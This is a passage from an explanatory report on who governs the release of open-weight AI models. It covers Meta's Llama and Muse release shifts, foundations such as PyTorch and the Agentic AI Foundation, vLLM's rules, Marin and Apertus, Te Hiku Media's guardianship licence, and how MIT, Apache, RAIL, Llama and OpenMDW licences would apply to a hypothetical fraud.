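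Hugging Face could not easily settle the matter because it could see who had uploaded the file but not what the companies had promised each other. The collaborators could have settled it before training by agreeing in writing who could publish the weights, under what name and after whose approval. A partnership agreement like the one behind OpenGPT-X is an obvious place for such a rule.

### How Meta changed its mind, twice

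Even when a single company has clear authority, its decisions can change with its strategy. With Llama, Meta opened more of its leading models than most large technology companies did. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future", partly because it would stop a few companies from holding all the power (Fortune, 2025). He also had a commercial reason, saying that the more people used Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better" (quoted by Linåker and colleagues).

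By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", because superintelligence would bring new safety concerns. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described this as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that Llama had received a "middling" response from users and in independent rankings, so Meta had less success with open models to protect.

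In August Meta turned back towards openness, publishing the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promising those of Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay released the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and criticised the idea that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few institutions to control. Fortune (2026) connected the change to competition from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models were getting close to the best American ones.

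The promise did not cover every model. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and a custom licence with some commercial limits. It withheld the more advanced Muse Wonder, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

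Zuckerberg's main argument for openness, that it prevents a dangerous concentration of power, was much the same in 2024 and in August 2026. Meta's practice changed twice in between, so the argument is a poor guide to what the company will publish next. Outsiders can't tell from the releases whether a developer that opens a weaker model and keeps its strongest one closed is being cautious or protecting a product it sells. Other companies have moved towards openness. OpenAI, which had long opposed opening its leading models, published two models called gpt-oss under a permissive licence in August 2025.

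When HashiCorp and Redis moved to more restrictive licences, their users could continue with forks. People who had built on Llama were in a weaker position when Meta changed its release policy. They could keep fine-tuning the weights they had, but few could afford to train a successor.

Meta's board is to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). According to the newsletter Sources, a new, independent committee of the board will do this. Approving the criteria is a real power, because strict ones could rule out a release that managers want. As described, however, the committee does not choose which models to open, and it is unclear from either account whether it can stop a release before the weights are out.

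Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the thresholds in the company's own framework but does not mention the committee. Meta published detailed results in the model card and promised the full evaluation report "soon", but the weights were already available for anyone to download.

### What the interviews leave open

Linåker and colleagues asked who holds authority in a project, not how they used it in particular decisions. Someone with the final say, like Torvalds, may rarely need to use it. The researchers do not follow any release from proposal to publication, so we cannot learn from them whether anyone at BigScience voted on publishing BLOOM, or whether Hugging Face's chief scientific officer ever overruled a working group.

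The sample also favours successful projects, because the researchers chose active, well-known models. They acknowledge that they may have missed failed or obscure ones, where disputes over release might be more common. Most projects had a single interviewee, nearly always speaking as a developer, and volunteers who felt ignored might describe Aya or Bielik differently. The 14 projects show that these five arrangements exist, but not how common each is. All 14 make language models, so the study does not cover a collaboration like Stable Diffusion's.

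Linåker and colleagues found it "striking" that responsible AI practices and safety, apart from copyright and data licensing, were "largely absent" from their interviews with developers. The projects may have given little thought to misuse, or the developers may not have brought safety up because the interviews lasted less than an hour and were about collaboration, motives and coordination. Some of the projects did work on safety. SpeakLeash surveyed people about toxicity, and BigScience wrote an ethical charter.

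Nobody has recorded an objection to a release. If a volunteer on one of these projects had found, a week before publication, that the model gave useful instructions for making a weapon, then judging from the interviews, the volunteer would have had to convince a manager at a company, the head of an institute or the founders of a foundation. The interviews do not show whether any project had a procedure for hearing such an objection, or whether a safety concern had ever delayed a release.

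## What do software foundations govern in AI?

AI companies have placed much of the software for training and running models under foundations, along with the protocols that connect models to other programs. With few exceptions, they have kept control of the models themselves. Software developers often set up or join a foundation so that a neutral body owns a project's name and sets the rules for who can publish it. Such an arrangement might have prevented the dispute between Runway and Stability AI over Stable Diffusion 1.5.

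### From training software to agents

Three bodies under the Linux Foundation hold many of the best-known projects. The oldest is LF AI & Data, which began in March 2018 as the LF Deep Learning Foundation. By October 2022 it had 51 member companies and hosted 42 projects (Osborne, 2024, *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*). Companies that donated projects included Tencent and the consultancy McKinsey. To donate a project, a company must belong to the Linux Foundation or have a member's endorsement. It pitches the project to a technical advisory council of people from existing projects and the premier member companies, and the council votes on whether to accept it.

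Meta set up the PyTorch Foundation in September 2022 to take over PyTorch, a framework that researchers use to build and train neural networks. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) lists the companies with seats on the first board: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. Since April 2025 the foundation has accepted other projects, and it now hosts six, according to the PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. They include vLLM, which runs trained models for large numbers of users, and Safetensors, a file format for storing weights. The foundation therefore looks after a format in which developers publish open-weight models, but not the weights themselves.

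The Agentic AI Foundation is newer and deals with AI agents. It started on 9 December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to outside tools and data. Block, a payments company, contributed an agent called goose. OpenAI (2025) contributed AGENTS.md, a format for a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a particular project. By October 2026 the foundation had more than 300 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), and ten projects, none of which is a model. Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists all ten, including a specification for sending the same request to different companies' models and a program from Alibaba for running agents in isolation.

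### What changes hands in a donation

A donated project comes under a new legal entity. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is now a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, whose policies govern the use of the project's trademarks, according to MCP's governance page. Projects usually have a charter too. The *Technical Charter* of Open Responses, one of the Agentic AI Foundation's newer projects, sets out a mission, limits the project to work that supports it and creates a technical steering committee. When Meta donated PyTorch, the new foundation took over the project's website, code repository and social media accounts, and began paying for hosting and events.

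The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on investments, budgets, member recruitment and which new projects to approve, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction (Model Context Protocol (2025)). According to the same announcement, "for MCP little changes".

That has proved accurate. Four months after the donation, Model Context Protocol (2026) named a second lead maintainer, Den Delimarsky. He and the first, David Soria Parra, both work for Anthropic. Under the project's rules, only lead maintainers can propose changes to its governance. Two-thirds of the core maintainers, the next level down, must then approve the change, and so must LF Projects. Anthropic's employees can't change the rules by themselves, but as long as both leads work there, nobody outside the company can propose a change.

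Companies also continue to supply much of the labour and equipment. The PyTorch Foundation says it could not sustain its automated testing without engineers and hardware from its members and partners, and names Meta, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as critical contributors. But a company that donates a project does give up the power to change its licence while keeping its name, a power that HashiCorp and Redis used with their own projects.

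### How vLLM makes decisions

vLLM's *Governance Process* describes how one of these projects runs from day to day. Committers can add changes to the code, and most of them look after a particular area. At least one committer must review and approve each proposed change, although the project's leaders can merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly. To appoint a new committer, the existing ones nominate someone privately, discuss the nomination, vote and then wait two weeks for objections. There is no fixed standard, but past candidates had submitted about 30 substantial changes and carefully reviewed about ten of other people's.

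Twelve core maintainers rank above the committers and act as a technical steering committee. They meet weekly, publish a quarterly roadmap and define the project's release strategy. When they can't reach a consensus, the five of them who are lead maintainers decide. The leads also settle contested nominations and adopt changes to the rules, but the document has no procedure for choosing or removing a lead, or for resolving a disagreement among the five.

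The PyTorch Foundation has no vote in any of this. Companies have no vote either, because committer status belongs to individuals and "no one buys their way into governance". But model providers and hardware makers belong to an informal advisory board, which the leaders consult mainly through a Slack channel.

vLLM's releases are new versions of its own software, not of models. The project aims to make adding new models easy, and its rules don't require anyone to check what a model can do before vLLM supports it. Kernel developers take the same approach to the programs that run on Linux, and it would be odd to expect more of serving software. But a well-governed project could therefore add support for a dangerous model without anyone there having a duty to notice the danger.

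### Why companies give projects away

Osborne studied 43 donations that companies made to the Linux Foundation's AI bodies between May 2018 and October 2022. The study draws on the donation pitches and announcements, a questionnaire that maintainers of 16 projects answered, and interviews with ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

Every maintainer who answered the questionnaire said attracting new contributors was an important reason for donating their project. Wider adoption was important to 88%, open governance to 81% and influence over industry standards to 63%. With only 16 answers, each project accounts for about six percentage points, so the exact order means little. Managers made the decision to donate in 44% of cases, while developers pushed for it in 38%.

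In the interviews, developers explained more of their reasoning for donating projects to foundations. The maintainer of Ludwig, a machine learning tool, said that engineers prefer not to contribute to a project started by a company that could be a competitor. He had donated Ludwig partly so that it would continue after he left the company that owned it. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for organising data work, had asked, "What will happen if your team does not exist tomorrow?" Kedro's developers also liked being able to use Slack and Discord, which their employer had restricted.

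Several people suspected that Meta had a more aggressive motive for donating PyTorch. One Kedro maintainer thought Meta had done it "to destroy TensorFlow", Google's rival framework, which did not have open governance. This is speculation by outsiders, because no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire. Osborne was also working as a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time. A British research council funded the study, and interviewees knew it was independent, but they may still have been polite about the foundation.

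Donors don't always get the contributors they hope for. Osborne describes a 2024 study by Yue and Nagle that found no net increase in PyTorch activity after the transfer. Meta contributed significantly less, chip makers contributed more, and app developers and cloud companies contributed about as much as before. Chip makers sell more if popular software runs well on their hardware, so they had a clear reason to invest once PyTorch no longer belonged to a competitor or customer.

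### Does neutrality favour the biggest members?

Critics see foundations as a form of competition between large companies. The political economist Nick Srnicek, whom Osborne quotes, argues that releasing AI software for free "obscures a significant capitalist battle between the major companies". Membership fees give the critics some support. Platinum membership of the Agentic AI Foundation costs $350,000, according to *Agentic AI Foundation* (Willison, 2025). Its eight founding platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies on the PyTorch Foundation's board vote on its strategic direction and see new features early. A foundation could treat all these companies fairly and still neglect a university that depends on the same software.

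The foundations reply that money and technical authority are separate. In the OpenInfra Foundation's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, the head of the PyTorch Foundation argues that foundations exist to give growing projects neutral ground, "not to centralize control". In the Model Context Protocol project, individuals hold membership instead of companies, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". Alibaba's head of development infrastructure said the company donated its project because "we don't want its future to be defined by a single company".

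This is a good answer to the fear that one firm will buy control, but a weaker one to the fear that a few firms will dominate together, because employers often pay the people who become maintainers to contribute. In OpenStack, a large cloud software project that had its own foundation, about 10% of companies made 80% of the code changes. That doesn't prove abuse, since somebody has to do the work, and a small user is probably safer with several powerful companies in charge than with one. A harder test would be a decision on which the large members and most users disagreed, but Osborne's study does not follow one.

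### RWKV, a model with a foundation

LF AI & Data hosts RWKV, a family of language models started by the developer Bo Peng. The project joined in September 2023 and describes itself as the first open source AI model to join the Linux Foundation. Its models use the same amount of memory however long the text is, so they cost less to run on long documents than most models do. One of them, Eagle 7B, was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 100 languages, and anyone can use it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

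LF AI & Data appears to play a small part in releasing RWKV's models. The foundation's announcement welcoming RWKV as a technical project does not mention any role for the foundation in approving new versions. For a release in August 2025, the European Open Source AI Index links to weights in Peng's own Hugging Face account. It also notes that the model card names some training datasets without detailing how the developers used them, which falls short of the Open Source AI Definition. Sponsors have supplied some of the project's computing power, and RWKV has publicly asked for donations of processor time. Foundation membership gave RWKV a neutral home, but as far as these accounts show, its founder still publishes the weights.

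### The Open Model Initiative

The Open Model Initiative was a more ambitious attempt, because its founders wanted to make a model together from the start. Three companies set it up in June 2024: Invoke, which makes image-generation software; Civitai, which runs a site for sharing image models; and Comfy Org, which develops a tool for combining them. They were reacting to licensing decisions that they thought made existing models hard for businesses to use. They wanted models for images, video and audio under irrevocable licences, with no recurring fees and no clause that could require users to delete their copies.

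In August 2024 the Linux Foundation (2024) welcomed the initiative and announced that a community-led steering committee would govern it. Members planned to survey the community, agree on technical standards, and assemble and caption a transparent training dataset. They would then complete an "alpha test model for targeted red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By the end of the year they would release an alpha version to the community, with scripts for fine-tuning it.

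Later that year the initiative moved to LF AI & Data as a "Sandbox" project. LF AI & Data's announcement repeated many of the aims but not the deadline, the dataset or the red teaming. The initiative now promised to support the development of models that met three criteria, rather than to release a model. The models had to be "true open source", with a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative; "capable" enough to be useful to creative workers; and "ethical". The last criterion meant dealing with substantiated complaints about a model's use of artists and other people without their consent, and did not cover other kinds of misuse.

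By 2026 the project was in its second phase, with a technical steering committee. Zhipeng Huang, who chairs it and sits on the board of LF AI & Data, lists members from Tencent, the Beijing Academy of AI, vLLM and several universities, as well as independent researchers. None of the three founding companies appears among the examples. The committee sets technical priorities and reviews proposals about model design, data and evaluation standards. Its programme has three parts:

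- speed contests, beginning with image generation, in which participants look for faster ways to train a model;
- "recipes" that explain how to reproduce each stage of making and running a model, from preparing data to serving it;
- shared benchmarks for skills such as understanding documents, reasoning about video and carrying out tasks as an agent.

All of this could help other people build models, and a speed contest is a sensible choice for a group without much computing power. But Huang's account of the first phase describes working groups and agreed priorities, not a model. The initiative had apparently still not released the alpha version it promised for the end of 2024.

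Huang does not mention a safety review either. The planned benchmarks measure what a model can do. A team could use some of them to look for dangerous abilities, but that is not their stated purpose. Huang refers to a charter that the committee will update as needed, but describes no provision in it for checking a model's safety or holding back a release. The initiative came closest to such a check with the red teaming in its 2024 plan. This would have applied to a specific model before publication, but it disappeared from the published aims within months.

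### Why companies keep their models

Cost is the most obvious reason foundations don't develop large models themselves, but it can't explain why companies don't donate models they have already trained. When the Open Model Initiative began, an analyst at the research firm Everest Group warned that developing language models had cost companies billions (Linux Pro Magazine's *Linux Foundation Adopts OMI to Foster Ethical LLMs*). By comparison, eight platinum memberships of the Agentic AI Foundation, at $350,000 each, add up to $2.8 million. BLOOM's volunteers still managed to train a large model, using a public supercomputer. Osborne found in 2024 that no company had transferred a model to a neutral foundation for open governance. When OpenAI announced its donation of AGENTS.md, a text format, it listed its gpt-oss models among its contributions to open source but gave the foundation only the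 format.

The speed at which models are replaced better explains why finished models are less likely to go to foundations. A protocol becomes more useful as more programs adopt it, so a company has good reason to place it permanently with a foundation. Choksi and colleagues found that users move on from most models within weeks or months. By the time a council had voted on a donated model and lawyers had transferred its name, many of its users might have left for a newer one. Even if a foundation owned Llama's weights and trademark, it would lack the means to train a successor.

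Osborne offers two further suggestions, explicitly as guesses. The first is that developers have no established way to govern a model openly, given the resources it takes to build and maintain one. The second is that companies may get what they want, such as wide adoption, simply by publishing the weights.

Liability could matter too. If a foundation published a model, anyone harmed by it would have an obvious organisation to sue, whereas a format for text files is unlikely to harm anyone. But Osborne's study does not mention liability as a reason, and in 2024 the Linux Foundation was willing to host an initiative that planned to release a model, so fear of lawsuits evidently did not rule the idea out.

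The most convincing reason is that the sponsors are rivals. Osborne cites research on the Linux Foundation which found that competitors there cooperate on "non-differentiating" work, which doesn't set their products apart. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gain from a common way of connecting models to tools, but they sell competing models. A foundation that depended on all three for money would struggle to choose whose model to develop. It would struggle even more to declare one member's model too dangerous to publish, since that would help the member's competitors.

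Companies that build products on other people's models, like the founders of the Open Model Initiative, have the most to gain from a shared model, but they are also much less able to pay for training one.

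## Can a public institution, an open lab or a language community be the steward?

Foundations struggle to govern models partly because their members sell competing ones. Universities, public laboratories and community organisations mostly do not have that problem, and some already train models or look after the data that models need. They more often lack computing power, money or legal protection.

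### Marin, an open lab

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs Marin as an "open lab". *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes the lab's aim as sharing the whole scientific process behind a model, including experiments and training logs, as well as the model itself.

An experiment starts as an issue, a public post on GitHub that states a hypothesis or goal. Someone then writes the code and submits it as a pull request. Under Marin's guidelines, the submission should include a test small enough to run on one local graphics card and a dry run of the full experiment, for reviewers to examine. The team later posts its conclusions, some of them casual. After testing z-loss, a technique for keeping training stable, the team wrote in Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* that z-loss "seems not harmful. We'll use it."

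The 32-billion-parameter model Marin 32B began as issue 1295, a plan to scale up the recipe the team had used for a model a quarter of the size. Training went as expected for about 70,000 steps, except that the model's prediction error spiked more often than the smaller model's had. People outside the team commented on the spikes while the run was still going, whereas few people outside Meta had the chance to comment on Llama at this stage. According to Marin's retrospective, some said the run was doomed, others hedged, and some thought the spikes looked acceptable.

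The team was free to ignore this advice, but it had less choice about hardware. Marin trains on TPUs, Google's AI processors, and works with Google as a partner. The 32B run moved between sets of TPUs, and the team changed its recipe to suit them. When it had three groups of processors, it cut the batch size (the number of text sequences the model processes before each update) to 7,680, which is divisible by three. It returned to 8,192 when it moved to other machines. An experiment that has passed review on GitHub therefore still needs a share of hardware that its reviewers do not control. Labour was less of an obstacle, since one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

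The public review of Marin did not cover safety. Marin's model card warns that the model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation" and recommends caution. The warning is candid, and the lack of safety work is common for a research model with no chatbot training, but the volunteers who closely studied the error curve had no comparable results on misuse to examine.

### Apertus, a public model

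In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a language model in two sizes. They published the weights, the training code and scripts for reconstructing the training data. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run for the larger version took around 6 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is an hour's work by one processor). CSCS, which granted the time on its supercomputer, Alps, is also one of Apertus's makers, whereas BigScience had to go through Hugging Face to deal with the public supercomputer it used.

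The wider Swiss AI Initiative is also publicly funded. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, allotted it 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to the board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The executive boards of ETH Zurich and EPFL approved a new body, the Swiss National AI Institute, which runs the initiative.

Several people and bodies share responsibility for the release of Apertus. The two universities and CSCS announced the release together. Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich lead the project, and Jaggi also sits on the initiative's steering committee, as EPFL's *Apertus* notes. For the current version, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) names itself as the provider in the training data summary that EU law requires. So it is clear who answers for Apertus, but harder to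 establish who gave the final approval or whether the steering committee could have refused it.

The public had little part in deciding how the model should behave. The developers wrote a charter of principles and used a range of other open-weight models to rate Apertus's answers against it, without direct human feedback. Schlag (2026), in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, says the charter reflects "our current view" of how AI models ought to behave. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list studying Swiss people's preferences as future work. Owners of the websites that supplied the data had more influence. If they had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, the developers also deleted their pages from copies collected in earlier years, which removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

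Apertus has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads it from the official page must also accept an acceptable-use policy. The policy makes users responsible for any personal data they process with the model and requires them to protect the universities against claims arising from their use. In *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant pointed out that someone who accepts the policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, and the next person then has to comply only with that licence. Some users pass the policy on anyway. For example, andreasmartin's *apertus v1.5 8b text*, a text-only version of the newer model, kept both the policy and the page where users accept it.

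### Has the promised upkeep happened?

The team promised to update Apertus regularly. The Institute cannot delete personal data from weights that other people have already downloaded, so the use policy said the Institute would regularly publish a file for filtering such data out of the model's output. The policy advised users to download the file every six months.

In July 2026 the team released an update, Apertus 1.5, which can also take in images and audio, handles texts four times as long and follows instructions better. But in late July, more than ten months after the original model's release, its official page, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still read, "Currently no output filter is provided."

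Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* includes the same sentence but omits the promise of a file. The developers now commit to acting on deletion requests by filtering their training data and publishing new weights at least twice a year. They advise users to replace their copies every six months. On that schedule, the next weights are due by January 2027.

Replacing the weights may not help someone whose details were in the original data. The developers made Apertus 1.5 by training the first version on trillions more tokens, so filtering the new data does not by itself remove what the model had already learned. Users who never download the new version get no correction, although the output filter could have worked with the old one.

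The Apertus team has done better at producing a new model than at repairing the old one, and the new model is less well documented. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the training-data summaries that developers publish under EU law. It gave the first Apertus release an A for transparency, with 92.9%. The lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the new release a C, with 54.2%, mainly because the developers disclosed that they used web crawlers but left out the details. They also released the 1.5 weights before the technical report and full benchmark results, which they promised "in the coming weeks". Even so, Apertus users know far more about their model than Llama users do.

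### Te Hiku Media and guardianship

Te Hiku Media, a radio station that became a media and technology organisation, belongs to five Māori iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. It held thousands of hours of archived Māori-language recordings, far too many to transcribe by hand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people used an app to record themselves speaking Māori, and within ten days it had hundreds of hours of speech, according to The Spinoff. It used machine learning to build a transcription tool and later a pronunciation app.

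Te Hiku describes its role as *kaitiakitanga*, roughly guardianship or trusteeship, rather than ownership of these recordings. Its account of its own work, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), explains that a guardian has duties to the people on the recordings, their ancestors and their descendants. Managing a recording properly includes knowing who is speaking and how they are related to others. Guardianship does not mean locking everything away, because knowledge kept even from a community's own members stops being passed on.

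The Kaitiakitanga License puts this into legal terms and has different versions for different tools, including one for the interface that lets other programs send speech to Te Hiku's models. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the forbidden uses, which include surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data and building collections of Māori text or speech. Under a behavioural-use licence, anyone who accepts the terms can normally start straight away, but Te Hiku grants access only to applicants whose intentions fit Māori customs and values and who sign a binding agreement. People who upload recordings to its transcription service remain the guardians of those recordings.

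A licence that requires users to ask permission is not open source. Te Hiku Media also calls its licence "living" and expects to change it. It refuses open access because, according to its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from public goods. If everyone can use Māori speech data, the companies with the most engineers and processors will gain most from it, and may sell the results back to the people who gave the recordings.

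Requiring developers to apply first has a real drawback. An advocate of open licences could argue that a language with few speakers needs all the developers it can get, and that a volunteer with a good idea may give up if they have to apply. But Te Hiku collected its recordings because people trusted it, and it might not have received them on open terms.

The licence is easiest to enforce while Te Hiku keeps its models behind an interface and can refuse applicants. If it published the weights, it would depend on the courts to enforce the licence. Kukutai warns that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. The licence also cannot bind a company that finds Māori speech elsewhere. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the organisation's critique of Whisper, OpenAI's speech model, as a "case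 study in Colonisation".

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, drafted for African datasets in a project led from the University of Pretoria, is meant to keep more of the benefits of openness. People in African and other developing countries can use and share the data on terms much like those of an ordinary open licence, while users elsewhere must also agree to give something back to the community the data came from. The terms therefore depend mainly on where users are based rather than what they intend to do. Unlike with Te Hiku, a student in Nairobi would not have to ask permission. But the licence still treats groups of users differently, which the Open Source Definition forbids for software, and its drafters have less control over copies once people start sharing them.

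### Public AI for the whole life of a model

Tan and colleagues share Te Hiku's view that free access mostly helps people who already have resources, but they want to address this with public money rather than restrictions. They argue that governments should pay for more than pre-training. After pre-training, someone still has to train the model to be useful, run it on expensive processors, collect feedback and keep it up to date, and companies now do most of this. Under their proposal for "public AI", universities, national laboratories, non-profits and other publicly accountable bodies would host and maintain models, and private companies would make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

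Part of this already exists. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, runs Apertus for the public on donated processors in several countries. Tan is affiliated with Public AI, so he has a stake in the idea, though the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of existing projects.

Funding is the most obvious weakness. The Swiss grant is 5 million francs a year, on top of the computing time. Tan and colleagues write that national projects elsewhere in Europe divided the available computing power until none had enough to build a leading model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million GPU hours across four supercomputers, but Tan and colleagues call the quality of its models so far "unremarkable". Public grants are also short. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, large computing grants last one year and small ones six months. That is long enough for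 an experiment, but a town hall that builds a service on a model needs someone to maintain the model for much longer.

Public projects also tend to be slower. Schlag compares the first Apertus with Llama 3, which Meta had released the year before. People downloaded Apertus about 1.8 million times by the end of 2025, but the total had only passed 2.2 million by late April 2026. Interest fell quickly, as it does for most models. Speed matters less to some users. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes Schlag as saying the project is "not about competing with frontier models". Public money can also produce very popular models in less crowded fields. The non-profit LAION used public supercomputers to train CLAP, which links sounds to descriptions. CLAP had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026,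 more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

Political control is harder to assess, because no government is known to have interfered with Apertus. Tan and colleagues accept that public bodies can be inefficient and open to capture, but point out that well-run ones have produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope. Unlike those projects, a public chatbot answers questions about politics and history, so a minister has much more reason to want a say in how it is trained. Tan and colleagues also suggest sharing control among several countries, as CERN does. That would make it harder for any one government to interfere, but would probably also slow down agreement on a release.

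For Māori speakers the state is not a neutral steward, because New Zealand's government suppressed their language for decades. Kukutai told The Spinoff that "Government has a hard time [giving up] control and stepping aside." Yet Te Hiku began its speech recognition work with a grant from a government fund for Māori technology and remained the guardian of the recordings.

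## Can a licence prevent misuse?

Unlike Te Hiku Media, a developer who puts weights on a public hub cannot turn applicants away and must rely on the licence, which is a permission with conditions attached. A licence changes what people may lawfully do with a model but leaves its capabilities the same, so it prevents misuse only when users choose to obey it or someone can make them.

### Three families of licence

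Permissive licences impose few conditions. The MIT licence lets people do anything with software as long as they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. Apache 2.0 also grants rights to the contributors' patents and requires anyone who changes a file to say so. Both are software licences, but many developers now use them for model weights. The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW-1.1, the newest of the three, specifically for models.

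Most behavioural-use licences belong to a family called Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). BigScience wrote one for BLOOM in 2022, with a list of 13 forbidden uses. Some are crimes almost everywhere, such as exploiting children. Others are ordinary activities that the drafters thought a language model would do badly, such as giving medical advice or helping police predict who will commit a crime. The makers of Stable Diffusion adapted this licence for images, and BigCode's version for its programming models added a ban on producing malware. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 model and software repositories had adopted such licences, according to a 2024 paper by Daniel McDuff and colleagues, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI*.

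Company licences, such as Meta's for Llama, combine bans on misuse with terms that protect the company's business. Llama's licence requires users to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids fraud, weapons development and military use, among other things. It also requires a separate agreement with Meta for any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released, which affects only Meta's largest rivals. Meta did not license Llama 4 to people or companies based in the European Union.

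| Licence | Forbidden uses | What distributors must pass on or display | Lawsuits that end permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | None | Copyright notice and licence text | None |
| Apache 2.0 | None | Licence, notices and a statement of changes | A patent suit over the work ends patent rights only |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | None | Licence and notices of origin | A patent or copyright suit over the materials ends all rights |
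| BLOOM's RAIL licence | 13 listed uses | Licence, notices, a statement of changes and the bans themselves | A patent suit over the model ends patent rights only |
| Llama 4 | Those in Meta's use policy | Licence, a "Built with Llama" notice and a model name starting with "Llama" | An intellectual property suit over the weights or outputs ends the licence |

### One fraud under each licence

Suppose a developer publishes a model and a marketing firm fine-tunes it to write letters. One of the firm's customers then uses it to pose as a bank and empty people's savings accounts. This is illegal whatever the licence terms, so the licence matters only for the further action it lets the developer take.

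If a firm's customer uses an open model to commit fraud, the MIT licence, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW-1.1 give the model's developer no way to act on the fraud. The customer has broken no licence condition and may keep using the model, even after a conviction. The developer can complain about the firm only if the firm removed the required notices. The firm has more options. Apache 2.0 allows it to put its own terms on its modifications, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can close the customer's account.

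BLOOM's licence requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to make its bans an enforceable term of their own agreements. It counts a hosted service as distribution, so the firm would have had to put the bans in its agreement with the customer in advance. The developer could pursue the firm for leaving them out. If the firm included them, it would have largely done its duty and could take action against the customer for breaking the agreement.

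The developer's claim against the customer depends on how the customer got the model. A customer who downloaded the fine-tuned weights should have received the licence with them and would be breaking its terms. If the customer only used the model through the firm's website, they probably have an agreement only with the firm. BLOOM's licence reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but the developer has no practical way to restrict a copy on a stranger's computer.

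Meta has the strongest rights of the three. Users of Llama promise not to commit fraud with the model or "allow others" to do so. If the firm knew about the customer and did nothing, Meta could argue that the firm broke the policy. Meta may end the licence for any breach, and the firm must then stop using the model and delete it. The firm must also cover Meta's losses if a third party brings a claim over the firm's use of the model, though this protects Meta rather than the people who lost their savings.

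Under both BLOOM's licence and Llama's, the developer's most useful rights are against a firm that offers the model to customers, because the developer can find the firm and the firm has a business to lose. Those rights could still prevent some misuse, since a firm that fears losing its model may check its customers more carefully. But if a fraudster downloads the original weights and fine-tunes them at home, there is no firm to check the fraudster or for the developer to hold to the licence.

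### What OpenMDW-1.1 contains

The Linux Foundation created OpenMDW because academic researchers wanted to publish models with their code, data and documents, but did not know which licence to put on which part. OpenMDW is one short licence that covers the whole package. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) gives the full text of version 1.1, which Dolan submitted to the Open Source Initiative on the Foundation's behalf.

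The licence defines "Model Materials" as one or more models, including their architecture and weights, and any related data, documents and software that the provider supplies under the agreement. It lets anyone "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". This permission covers copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights, whereas the MIT licence does not list the kinds of right it covers.

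A model released under OpenMDW is not necessarily open source AI, because the provider decides what goes into the package and may include only the weights.

OpenMDW places no duties on people who use the materials privately. Those who distribute any part must include the licence and any applicable copyright or origin notices. Unlike Apache 2.0, OpenMDW does not require them to say what they changed. This saves work for honest developers, but someone who removes a model's safeguards and republishes it can also comply without disclosing the change.

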